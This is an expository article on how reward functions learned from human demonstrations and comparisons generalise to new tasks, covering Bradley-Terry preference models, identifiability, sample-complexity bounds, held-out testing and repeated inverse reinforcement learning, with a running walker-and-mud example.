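# Generalisation from few training tasks when learning reward functions from human feedback

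## How a learned reward can fit every training task and still be wrong

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a system works out from human feedback what it should aim for. The feedback can be a demonstration, where the system records a person doing the task, or a comparison, where a person picks the better of two outcomes. From this data the system builds a reward function, which gives each outcome or state a number, higher for what the person prefers. An agent then acts to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers use this method when nobody can write a good reward function by hand. For instance, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human comparisons.

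People give feedback in a limited set of tasks, and the agent later has to act in others. A reward function can reproduce every choice a person made and still lead to bad choices in a task that person never saw. Noise in the data can cause this, but it can also happen with flawless data if several reward functions explain the data equally well, and then more data of the same sort will not help.

### Tasks, rewards and regret

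An environment consists of states, the actions available in them, and the dynamics, which are the probabilities that a given action leads from one state to another. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. A task is an environment together with something to achieve in it. In a training task, the person gives feedback that the learner uses. Researchers keep test tasks out of learning and use them only to check the result.

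Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward in its most common form, a weighted sum:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

Each φ is a feature, a measurable property of the state *s* and action *a*, and each *w* is that feature's weight. The sum runs over all *k* features. For a walker crossing a field, the features might be the minutes taken and the numbers of mud patches and grass patches crossed. The designer chooses the features, and the learner estimates the weights. Many newer systems replace the sum with a neural network, so the designer doesn't have to list the features. A network can also represent far more functions, including bad ones.

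Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from demonstrated behaviour. Preference learning infers it from choices between pairs of outcomes, and for that it needs a link between reward and choice. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model. In the textbook version, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, every item has a hidden strength *p*, and a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* / (*p<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>j</sub>*). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward *r* gives

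$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

The probability that the judge picks one item over the other depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the judge picks each item half the time. If one item's reward is higher by one point, the judge picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by two points, 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues applied the formula to video clips one or two seconds long, with *r* as the total predicted reward over the clip. They then trained a neural network to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the sum, over all comparisons, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer.

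How wrong is a learned reward? Comparing its numbers with the true ones is a poor measure, as Arora and Doshi point out, because doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, while two rewards that agree nearly everywhere can produce very different behaviour. Counting the states in which the agent acts wrongly has its own defect, since one wrong move in a critical state may ruin the task. They settle on the loss in value, which is closely related to regret:

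$$\text{Regret} = V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi)$$

Here *V* is the expected total of the true reward, π* is the policy that maximises it, and π̂ is the policy that the learned reward produces. Computing regret requires knowing the true reward, so researchers use regret mostly in test beds where they wrote that reward themselves. Elsewhere they use the share of wrong choices instead.

### Noisy data and a flexible model

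People make mistakes when they give feedback, and a flexible model can learn those mistakes along with the preferences. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) reduces the problem to three options. The true reward is 1 for option 1 and 0 for options 2 and 3. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of option 1 with option 2 but only one of option 1 with option 3.

In the single comparison between options 1 and 3, a Bradley-Terry judge prefers the worse option with probability 1/(1+*e*), about 0.27. If that happens, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the model raises the reward of option 3, because no other answer involves option 3. A learner that minimises the loss completely puts option 3 infinitely far above option 1, and an agent that follows this learned reward gets 0 instead of 1. The thousand answers about option 2 don't correct the error, because the model has a separate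 number for each option. If all the options had shared two or three weights, the learner would have had to trade off fitting this one answer against fitting the rest.

More data can fix this if each pair keeps its share of the comparisons, because the estimate then converges to the true reward. But for any number of comparisons above 500, Zhu and colleagues construct a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the learned reward's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds the true reward's by an arbitrarily large amount. In their problem, the rare pair appears on average once in the whole dataset, however large the dataset is. Coverage (how much of the range of states and features the training data include) therefore matters as well as the number of comparisons.

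Practitioners guard against overfitting in several ways. Christiano and colleagues held back 1/*e* (roughly 37%) of the data to check each reward predictor, and penalised large network weights just enough to keep the held-back error between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training error. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps the probability of any answer from falling below 5% and stops a single mistake from pushing the learned reward to an extreme. *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, says that the model's developers found their reward models memorised so heavily that performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. They trained for only one pass, then added a second stage on about 350,000 higher-quality samples.

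### Perfect data and several rewards

Even without noise, a learner can get the reward wrong. Suppose a walker's true costs (negative rewards) are 1 per minute, 3 per mud patch and 0 per grass patch. In the training task, she can take a clean route of 10 minutes or a 6-minute route across two patches, each both muddy and grassy. She takes the clean route. The learner gets the cost of a minute right but assigns 3 to each grass patch and 0 to each mud patch.

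| Route | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 10 minutes, clean | 10 | 10 |
| Training: 6 minutes, two patches of muddy grass | 12 | 12 |
| Test: 10 minutes, clean | 10 | 10 |
| Test: 6 minutes, two patches of dry grass | 6 | 12 |

The learned reward has no error on the training task, but in the test task it leads the agent to take the 10-minute route even though the 6-minute route has no mud, which gives a regret of 4.

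Let *m* be the penalty for mud and *g* the penalty for grass. The walker's choice shows that 10 is less than 6 + 2(*m* + *g*), so *m* + *g* must exceed 2, but it doesn't limit how the sum divides between the two. If she repeats the choice a thousand times without error, the learner gets only the same inequality. Noisy answers would give the learner more information. Under Bradley-Terry she takes the clean route 88% of the time, and from that frequency the learner can work out that *m* + *g* is exactly 3. But the true reward and the wrong one both predict 88%, so more answers can't distinguish them, and both would get the same score on held-back answers from the same field.

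Adding one task with dry grass can distinguish the true reward from the learned one. If the walker crosses two dry patches to save four minutes, *g* must be below 2, which rules out the learned reward. Even if her answers are noisy, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 0.98 and the learned reward gives it 0.12, so a single answer multiplies the odds in favour of the true reward by about eight. The true value of *g* is zero, but a value of 1.5 would also fit her answer, and it would lead to the wrong route in a field where crossing two dry patches saves only two minutes.

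The feasible reward set is the set of all rewards that explain the feedback so far, which *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes as the entire set of objectives that the demonstrator may be pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already noted that a large set of rewards makes any one observed policy optimal. An extreme example is the reward that gives zero to everything, which makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated one. To choose among these rewards, Ng and Russell preferred the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

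*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much ambiguity about the reward each kind of feedback leaves when the data are unlimited. If a person with Bradley-Terry noise compares every possible fragment of behaviour in an environment, the answers determine the whole reward except on transitions that cannot occur there. Dry grass cannot occur in the walker's training field, so the comparisons don't determine the penalty for crossing it. Optimal demonstrations leave much more undetermined. For most kinds of feedback, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent stays in the environment where the feedback came from, so the walker's learner would keep choosing correctly on muddy grass.

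A learned reward that fits every training task can still be wrong in a new environment, even if every state is familiar. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A reward of 0 for both states has the same average as a reward of +10 for A and −10 for B. Only the average affects behaviour, so no demonstration can distinguish the two rewards. If the odds change to 90:10 in favour of A, the averages become 0 and 8. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's dynamics differ from the old, a learner with this ambiguity may have learned a reward with any average. The result requires a reward that can depend on the state an action leads to. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, this particular ambiguity disappears, which is one argument for restricting the form of a reward before learning it.

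A more cautious rule for choosing within the feasible set can cap the learner's loss, but it cannot identify the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing rules into those that pick an arbitrary reward from the set, those that minimise the worst possible regret, and those that minimise average regret. Suppose the walker's learner knows that *m* + *g* is 3 and that neither cost is negative. Faced with dry grass, it could lose 4 by taking the long route (if grass costs nothing) and 2 by taking the short one (if grass costs 3). Minimising the worst case selects the short route, as does averaging over all the splits, and this is the right choice. Faced with two patches of bare mud, however, the learner does the same sums, takes the short route again and loses 2, because it still cannot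 tell mud from grass. There is also no obviously neutral way to average. Lazzati and Metelli show that the popular choice, equal weight on all rewards between −1 and 1, favours some policies over others before any data arrive.

In practice, noise and ambiguity often occur together. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Erickson, Dragan and colleagues (2022) learned rewards that had very low error on held-out data but failed in unfamiliar states. Noisy answers made this worse, and so did distractor features. These features occur alongside what the person wants but are not the reason for it, as grass occurs alongside mud in the training field.

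### New examples, new tasks and new rewards

"More data" can therefore mean several things. Asking the walker about the same field again gives new examples from an old task, which average out her mistakes. Showing her a field with dry grass gives a new task with the same reward, which can shrink the feasible set. Asking another person, who has their own view of mud, gives a new task with its own reward.

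Adding feedback consistent with a single reward never enlarges the feasible set, but may leave it unchanged. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, prove this for groups of imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared level of imperfection, and show exactly when adding another demonstrator shrinks the set.

Changing the environment is a reliable way to narrow the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that demonstrations of one reward in two sufficiently different environments can determine that reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gave a test, which a computer can run, for whether two environments differ enough. The test assumes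 a demonstrator who acts optimally apart from a known tendency to vary her actions. After watching her in one environment, the learner can still assign any long-run value to each state and find a reward to match, so there are as many free numbers as states. A second environment adds a second set of equations for the same reward. If the two sets together have rank one less than twice the number of states, the only remaining unknown is a constant added to every reward. The environments can be quite similar. In a grid of 100 squares, it was enough that a random move replaced the chosen one 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other.

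An agent also doesn't need to recover the reward fully to act optimally. Rolland and colleagues show that demonstrations in two environments determine the best behaviour in a third if and only if watching the demonstrator in the third would rule out no more rewards. The field of dry grass fails this condition, because watching the walker there would rule out more. A windy grid of 400 states met it after four demonstrators, each under a different pattern of wind. Further demonstrators ruled out no more rewards, and an agent trained on the recovered reward acted optimally under a new pattern. This worked even though no number of demonstrators can fully determine the reward in that grid, because the wind blows independently of the agent's actions. These results are for small environments where the demonstrators' policies are known exactly. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the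 estimated dynamics can make the rank calculation wrong, and they give a stricter check for that case. No set of tasks can distinguish rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every possible task, but an agent doesn't need to distinguish them.

All of this assumes one shared reward. Arora and Doshi describe an early method, maximum margin planning, that makes this assumption. Each demonstration may have its own states, actions and dynamics, but a single reward has to explain them all. Suppose a second walker, in rubber boots, takes the short route across the muddy grass. For him *m* + *g* is less than 2, while for the first walker it is more than 2, so a learner that pools their choices as if they came from one person cannot find a reward that fits. It has to give each walker separate weights. What it learned from one can then help with the other only through something the two rewards have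 in common, perhaps that most people hardly mind walking on grass.

### A wrong reward or a wrong policy

An agent can also fail in a new task when its reward is correct. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews the large literature on this problem. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, researchers usually train a policy on 200 levels of a game and then test it on the full range. The reward comes from the game's score rather than human feedback, but policies trained on such fixed sets can still do badly on levels that differ only slightly from the training levels.

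In one of these games, CoinRun, a wrong policy and a wrong reward can lead to the same behaviour. The coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level during training, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) recounts that agents can mistake running to the right for getting the coin. In that case the reward was correct and the policy was wrong. Suppose instead that the learner had inferred, from a person's comparisons of game clips, a reward for being far to the right. The agent would still run past a coin in the middle of the level, and better training would make it do so more dependably.

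To tell the cases apart, one can split the agent's total shortfall in true reward at the policy that would be best under the learned reward:

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{\text{agent}}) = \big[V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[V(\hat\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{agent}})\big]$$

The first bracket is the regret due to the learned reward, and the second is what the agent loses by failing to follow that reward. With only two routes to choose from, an agent can follow any reward perfectly, so the walker's regret of 4 comes entirely from the first bracket. In larger environments nobody can compute the ideal policy, so the retraining test approximates it by training a new agent from scratch on the learned reward. The second bracket can also be negative. An agent that ignored the learned reward and tossed a coin to choose between the two routes over dry grass would have an expected regret of 2, compared with 4 for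 the agent that followed the learned reward.

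## How many tasks to train on, how many examples in each, and how many to hold out

The walker's learner trained on only one field. If it trains on several, drawn at random from the fields the agent may later cross, a short calculation gives an upper bound on how often the learned reward can fail in a new one. The calculation assumes that all the tasks share one reward.

### A guarantee from random training tasks

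Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set *H* of candidate rewards, which the designer fixes before seeing any data. With three features and ten possible weights for each, *H* contains 1,000 rewards. A candidate fails on a task if it leads the agent to the wrong choice, and its error rate is the share of all possible tasks on which it fails. The learner sees *n* independent random tasks and picks any candidate that fails on none of them.

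A candidate with an error rate above ε gets a random task right with probability below 1 − ε. It gets all *n* right with probability below (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is at most *e*<sup>−ε*n*</sup>. There are at most |*H*| such candidates, so the probability that even one of them survives all the training tasks is at most |*H*|*e*<sup>−ε*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

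$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen reward's chance of error on a fresh task is no higher than this limit. For 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.99 after 10 tasks and 0.099 after 100. The limit at 10 tasks is weak partly because of the exponential approximation. Without the approximation, the limits are 0.63 and 0.094, so the guarantee after 10 tasks is still weak.

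The number of tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Adding a fourth feature with ten possible weights makes *H* ten times larger, but keeping the limit at 0.1 takes only 23 more tasks. In the lecture slides *Foundations for Machine Learning*, Stefanus (2018) states the general result in words: a learner that chooses from a finite set of candidates won't overfit if its training sample is large enough for the size of that set.

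The result also requires at least one candidate that fits every training task. Noisy feedback can make that impossible, and the standard guarantee for noisy data requires more tasks. It takes 530 tasks to be 95% sure that every candidate's error rate on the training tasks is within 0.1 of its true error rate, whereas 100 were enough to bring the noise-free limit below 0.1. In both cases *n* is the number of tasks, so a thousand choices in ten fields still give an *n* of 10.

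Drawing the tasks at random matters just as much. Suppose 5% of all fields have dry grass. Ten random fields will include none of them 60% of the time, and a reward that gets every dry field wrong and every other field right has an error rate of only 5%, which the guarantee allows. If the agent then moves to a region where most fields are dry, the guarantee no longer applies, because the new tasks come from a different mix.

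The bound is almost useless for large neural networks. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can represent up to 2<sup>32,000,000</sup> different functions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million, so the bound stays above 1 until the learner has trained on more than 22 million tasks. The network may still do well, because the bound covers the worst function that fits the data and a training method may favour much better ones. But we can't tell whether it does by counting functions.

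### More tasks or more examples in each

People have limited time for giving feedback, so a designer has to divide it between tasks and examples. For a language model, each prompt would be a task and each comparison of two replies an example. A simple average is enough to show the trade-off. Suppose the learner wants to know what a patch of mud costs on average, and the mud is deeper in some fields than in others. It gets *m* noisy readings in each of *n* fields. The expected squared error of the overall average is

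$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

Here σ<sub>b</sub>² is the variance between tasks (how much the true cost differs from field to field), and σ<sub>w</sub>² is the variance within a task (the noise in a single reading). The noise averages out over all *nm* readings, but the differences between fields average out only over the *n* fields, however many readings there are per field. With σ<sub>b</sub>² = 1, σ<sub>w</sub>² = 4 and 100 readings in total, the error is as follows.

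| Design | Error from differences between tasks | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks of 20 examples | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 20 tasks of 5 examples | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 50 tasks of 2 examples | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 100 tasks of 1 example | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Even unlimited readings in the same five fields would leave an error of 0.20. If the only limit is the total number of examples, taking each one from a new task is always at least as good as taking several from the same task.

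Setting up a task often costs something too. A robotics laboratory may have to build a new scene, and a market researcher has to recruit a new person. If a new task costs as much as *c* examples, the error for a given budget is lowest when

$$m = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

With the variances above, if setting up a task uses as much of the budget as 100 examples, the best *m* is 20. A budget equivalent to 600 examples then covers five tasks of 20 examples each, which is the allocation that did worst in the table. With two examples per task, the same budget would still cover only five tasks, and the error would rise to 0.60.

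Fewer tasks are also right when the tasks hardly differ. If σ<sub>b</sub>² is 0.01, five tasks with 20 readings each and fifty tasks with 2 readings each give almost the same error, 0.042 and 0.040. Another reason to use fewer tasks, with more readings in each, is that the designer may want each task's own value as well as the average. Two readings estimate a single field's cost with an error of 2, which is larger than the variance between fields, so it would be better to ignore the readings and guess the overall average. Twenty readings reduce that error to 0.2.

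### When more questions stop helping

In the formula, the twentieth answer in a task is as useful as the first. Market researchers have data on whether this is true. In conjoint analysis, a respondent chooses between several products that differ in attributes such as brand and price, and researchers infer how much weight the person gives each attribute. They often use a logit model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. Each respondent has their own reward, so each respondent is a task in the variance formula and each question is an example.

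Johnson and Orme (1996), in *How Many Questions Should You Ask in Choice-Based Conjoint Studies?*, reanalysed 21 commercial studies that asked each person between 8 and 20 questions. To measure error, they divided respondents into random halves, estimated the average weights from each half, and took one minus the squared correlation between the two sets of estimates. Doubling the number of questions per person cut this error by 28% on average. They concluded that this helps about as much as doubling the respondents, which they expected to cut the error by 29% because precision grows with the square root of the sample size.

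That comparison probably overstates the benefit of extra questions. When errors are small, one minus a squared correlation shrinks in proportion to the variance of the estimates, not its square root, so doubling the respondents should cut it by about half. In the nine studies where half the questions already gave an error below 10%, using all the questions cut the error by about a third. This suggests that extra questions help, but less than extra respondents, as the formula predicts. Johnson and Orme warn against taking their rule to the extreme of one respondent with an endless interview.

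Johnson and Orme also found that people's answers change during an interview. Later answers were slightly more consistent, and the importance of brand relative to price fell by about 20% from the first half to the second. They didn't know which half was right, but suggested that early answers may resemble impulse purchases and later ones more considered purchases.

Most of those studies had no separate questions for checking predictions. *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* (Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues, 2022) used one that did. Seventy people each made 20 choices between four laptops and one test choice between six. Li and colleagues estimated each person's weights from the first two answers, then the first three, and so on up to all 20. Each time, they computed the probability that the estimate gave to the laptop the person picked in the test choice. The average probability peaked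 at 69% after six questions among people who made the test choice last, and at 56% after three among those who made it first.

Eye tracking suggested part of the reason. People looked at 77% of the information in the first question but only 61% in the last, and they increasingly compared the laptops on a few attributes. They seem to have developed a routine for the questionnaire that they didn't use for the test choice. A study with one test choice and 70 people can't establish that six questions is the right number in general. Li and colleagues also analysed answers about taking money now or more money later. Predictions of answers in a similar task were most accurate after seven questions, but the accuracy of credit score predictions levelled off without falling.

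If answers drift like this, adding examples to the same task introduces a bias that the variance formula leaves out. This is another reason to spread the examples over more tasks, or at least to vary the format of the questions, as Li and colleagues recommend.

### Why the tasks have to differ

A learner may learn very little from a hundred tasks if they all resemble each other. Suppose again that all the fields share one reward. Each muddy field gives one reading of the combined penalty for grass and mud, and each dry field gives one reading of the grass penalty alone, both with a noise variance of 4. The learner estimates the mud penalty by subtracting the average dry reading from the average muddy one, so it needs both kinds of field.

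With 99 muddy fields and one dry one, the squared error is 4/99 + 4/1, or about 4.04. With 50 of each, it is 4/50 + 4/50, or 0.16. That is about 25 times smaller for the same number of tasks.

Multi-task learning theory reaches a similar conclusion for tasks that have one reward each. It assumes that the rewards differ but use common features, which the learner has to discover. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, which went online in 2011, Baxter shows that the number of examples required in each of *n* tasks is of the order

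$$m = O\!\left(k + \frac{W}{n}\right)$$

where *k* is the number of features and *W* measures how complex the possible features are. Each task has to pay for its own *k* weights, but the tasks share the cost of finding the features. Suppose *k* is 10 and *W* is 1,000, and ignore the constants that the *O* notation hides. A person whose reward the learner studies alone would have to supply about 1,010 examples, while each of 100 people studied together would have to supply only 20. For the features to work well on new tasks too, Baxter shows that a number of training tasks of the order of *W* is enough.

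*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) proves a similar result for a much wider range of models. The total number of training examples needed grows with the complexity of the shared features plus the complexity of one task's own function multiplied by the number of training tasks. A learner that has found accurate features then needs only enough examples of a new task to learn that task's own function. The proof requires diverse training tasks, because a feature that merges mud and grass would fit the data from any number of walkers who cross only muddy grass.

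*Transformers as Algorithms* (2023), which studies neural networks that learn a new task from examples in their input, defines task diversity using two numbers, ν and ε. A new task is (ν, ε)-diverse over the training tasks if, for any two learning methods, the difference in their errors on the new task is at most the difference in their average errors on the training tasks, divided by ν, plus ε. If ν is 0.1, each point of avoidable error on the training tasks can become ten points on the new one. With unlimited examples but few tasks, the avoidable error on the training tasks falls to zero, but the learner may gain little on a new task because ε can stay large.

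More variety isn't always better, though. Baxter warns that treating too many tasks as related can harm learning, and that it is often unclear whether a task belongs with the others. A walker in rubber boots adds useful variety if he shares the other walkers' features, but if he judges a route by something none of them care about, his data may make the shared features worse for everyone. These theorems also give only how fast the requirement grows, so a designer can't use them to calculate how many tasks a particular project needs.

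### Testing on tasks that the learner has not seen

Because the theory rarely gives a usable number, researchers measure test-task error directly, which requires holding back whole tasks. Holding back a random tenth of the examples would test the learner on the same tasks it trained on. In the example of five fields with 20 readings each, if the learner predicts a further reading in one of those fields from that field's own average, its expected squared error is 4.2, almost all of it noise. In a new field it can use only the overall average, and the expected squared error is 5.24. Testing on held-back examples from the original five fields would therefore underestimate the error in a new field.

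*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) is an early study that tested learned rewards in a different place from the training examples. An outdoor robot plans its path on a cost map, a grid that assigns a cost to crossing each cell. Engineers usually tuned the rule that turned sensor data into costs by hand, and Ratliff and colleagues wanted to learn it from example paths. Each training task is a map on which a person has marked a path, and all the maps share one set of weights.

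The learner seeks weights under which each person's path scores higher than every alternative on the same map. The required margin is larger for alternatives that stray further from the person's path, and the training objective penalises any shortfall. All weights start at zero. At each step, the learner finds the best path on each map under the current weights, with a bonus for cells that the person avoided. It then compares that path's features with those of the person's path and shifts the weights in favour of the person's path. It repeats this step many times. The bonus enforces the margin, because the person's path has to score higher than alternatives that have the bonus added.

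Ratliff and colleagues designed the method for many maps, but in their experiment with satellite images they gave it a single example path for each behaviour. In a separate region of the map, the planner kept to roads if its example had followed a road, and to trees if its example had gone through trees. In another experiment, which used laser data from a helicopter, the planned paths in a held-out region often matched the ones a person wanted, and where they differed they still avoided buildings and grass.

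They also trained a classifier to predict the next cell directly, without learning any costs. It was right 70% to 85% of the time but still produced poor paths. If errors were independent, a classifier that is right 85% of the time would get 20 steps in a row right only 4% of the time, so it can score well on single steps and still fail at the task. The results for maximum margin planning are mostly pictures of individual paths from one or two areas. They show that a reward can transfer to new areas, but not how often it will. Ratliff and colleagues did prove that when maps arrive one at a time, the total loss grows more slowly than the number of maps, provided some set of weights fits every map with the required margin.

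When tasks are scarce, researchers can leave out one at a time. With eight tasks, they train on seven and test on the eighth, repeat this until each task has been left out once, and average the eight results. This uses every task for both training and testing, but never in the same run. The runs share most of their training tasks, so the eight results are not independent. *Including Holdout Choice Tasks in Conjoint Studies* (Orme, 2015) describes a version for groups of people, which divides 600 respondents into four blocks of 150 and predicts each block's answers from the other 450 people.

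Designers usually try several learned rewards before choosing one, so they need validation tasks that are separate from both the training tasks and the final test tasks. Suppose a designer tries 20 rewards on the same 10 test tasks, and each has a true error rate of 20%. A single reward passes all ten tasks with probability 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. If the rewards fail independently, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the 20 gets a perfect score. A designer who picks that reward and reports its score has fitted the choice to the test tasks, even though no learner trained on them. The designer can avoid this by using validation tasks to choose a reward, then running only that reward on the test tasks, once.

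### How precise a held-out test is

Even an honest test on a few tasks gives only a rough answer. If a learned reward fails on a share *p* of all tasks, the share of failures in a test on *m* random tasks has a standard error (its typical distance from *p*) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

If the true error rate is 20%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 13 percentage points with 10 test tasks and 4 with 100. Testing a hundred examples from ten tasks isn't equivalent to testing a hundred tasks, because examples within a task tend to succeed or fail together.

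If the reward passes every test, the formula gives a misleading standard error of zero, and the argument behind the finite-set guarantee works better. Training has already fixed the one reward being tested, so |*H*| is 1 and only ln(1/δ) remains in the numerator. For δ = 0.05 that is almost exactly 3, so the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3/*m*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which advises on judging drug safety, recommends it for samples above 30.

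Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact upper limit on the error rate after *m* test tasks without a failure as 1 − δ<sup>1/*m*</sup>, which also works for small samples. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the error rate could still be as high as 26% after ten passes out of ten. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 test tasks without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. Picking the best of 20 candidates on the same test tasks adds ln 20 to the numerator of the approximate limit, doubling the limit from about 3/*m* to about 6/*m*.

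The limit holds only if the test could have revealed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* considers how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a count of zero. If every reward in the feasible set picks the same route in a test field, that field can't reveal a failure in the learned reward, and adding more such fields won't reveal one either.

Market researchers have studied how many holdout choice tasks they need. These are questions that respondents answer but researchers exclude when estimating the weights. In *How Many Holdout Tasks for Model Validation?*, Chrzan (2015) ran a simulation to check how often holdout tasks could be used to distinguish a correct model from a wrong one. He built artificial respondents from the estimated weights of 620 real people, then added two effects that the wrong model left out. He estimated both models on half of the respondents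 and had the other half answer up to 20 holdout tasks.

When the added effects were of medium size, the correct model won 71% of the time with two questions, 80% with five and 97% with fifteen. Its win was statistically significant 16%, 44% and 88% of the time, respectively. When the effects were small, the wrong model won as often as the correct one, even with all 20 questions. Even when the effects were large, about a third of the individual questions favoured the wrong model, although 310 simulated people answered each one. More answers to those questions would have made the wrong result more certain, so the test needed more questions.

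Sawtooth Software, which published Chrzan's study, made two holdout questions the default in its survey program. Orme, who works there, wrote that two are probably enough only to reveal a major mistake. He also advised repeating at least one holdout question, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. If respondents give the same answer to a repeated question only half the time, a model that correctly predicts 50% of their choices may be about as accurate as any model can be.

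## Repeated inverse reinforcement learning and its bounds on the number of tasks

The guarantee for a finite set of rewards holds only if the training tasks are a random sample of the tasks the agent will later face. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did not require that condition. They studied an agent that acts on behalf of one person in a long series of tasks, and worked out how many tasks it takes to learn her reward, or at least how many mistakes the agent can make. The answer depends heavily on who picks the tasks.

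### A hidden reward that stays the same

The person has her own reward, θ\*, which is the same in every task and unknown to the learner. Each task adds a second reward, *R*, which the learner knows, and the person acts to maximise θ\* + *R*. For a self-driving car, *R* might reward completing a parallel-parking manoeuvre, while θ\* covers courteous driving. A car that maximised *R* alone could park perfectly but block in the cars next to it. Tasks may also differ in their dynamics and starting states, but they share the same states, actions and discount factor γ, a number below 1 that reduces the value of a reward for each step it lies in the future.

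Both rewards depend only on the state, and every entry of θ\* lies between −1 and 1. A policy's occupancy, η, lists the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. The value of a policy is then

$$V = \sum_{s} \big(\theta^*(s) + R(s)\big)\,\eta(s)$$

The shares add up to 1, so this is an average reward per step.

Amin and colleagues call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if both have the same optimal policies in every possible task, which makes them impossible to tell apart. They prove that this happens only when the two rewards differ by the same constant in every state. Adding a constant *c* to every state raises the value of every policy by *c*, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. To prove the other direction, they take two rewards, θ and θ′, whose difference varies from state to state, and build a task that separates them. They set *R* to −θ′,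 so someone whose reward is θ′ gets a total of zero in every state and all her policies are optimal. Someone whose reward is θ gets more in some state *j* than in some state *i*. If she starts in *i* and can either stay there or move to *j* permanently, staying is suboptimal for her but optimal for the person whose reward is θ′. The learner removes the remaining constant by setting the reward of one reference state to zero.

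The known reward *R* also fixes the scale of θ\*. The precursor to this work, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), studied tasks without *R*, where no task can distinguish θ\* from 2θ\*. Adding *R* makes this possible. If a task gives the walker a reward of 0.5 for crossing a patch of mud, she crosses when her penalty for the mud is 0.4 but not when it is 0.8.

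### When the learner designs the tasks

In the easier case, the learner can set any task and gets an optimal demonstration each time. Amin and colleagues use one environment throughout and change only *R*. In every state except the reference state, the person can stay put or move to the reference state, where she remains and earns nothing. If she stays in state *s*, then θ\*(*s*) + *R*(*s*) cannot be negative, and if she leaves, it cannot be positive. Her choice therefore shows whether θ\*(*s*) lies above or below −*R*(*s*). The learner uses this to run a binary search, picking each *R*(*s*) to halve the remaining range. For a state whose true reward is 0.3, the search runs as follows.

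| Task | *R*(*s*) | θ\*(*s*) + *R*(*s*) | Her choice | Range left for θ\*(*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | stay | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | leave | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.05 | stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | −0.075 | leave | 0.25 to 0.375 |

The learner's estimate is the midpoint of the last range, 0.3125. The original range from −1 to 1 has a width of 2, so after *n* tasks the midpoint is at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> from the truth. Three tasks guarantee an accuracy of only 0.125, so an accuracy of 0.1 takes four tasks and 0.01 takes seven. In general, accuracy ε takes *O*(log(1/ε)) tasks.

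The number of tasks needed doesn't depend on the number of states, because each state has its own *R*(*s*) and the learner runs all the searches at once. A demonstration in this theory shows what the person does from every state she might start in. With 100 states, demonstrations on four tasks give 4 × 99 = 396 yes-or-no answers. If she could show only one starting state at a time, she would have to give 396 demonstrations, so even a small number of tasks can require a lot of work from her.

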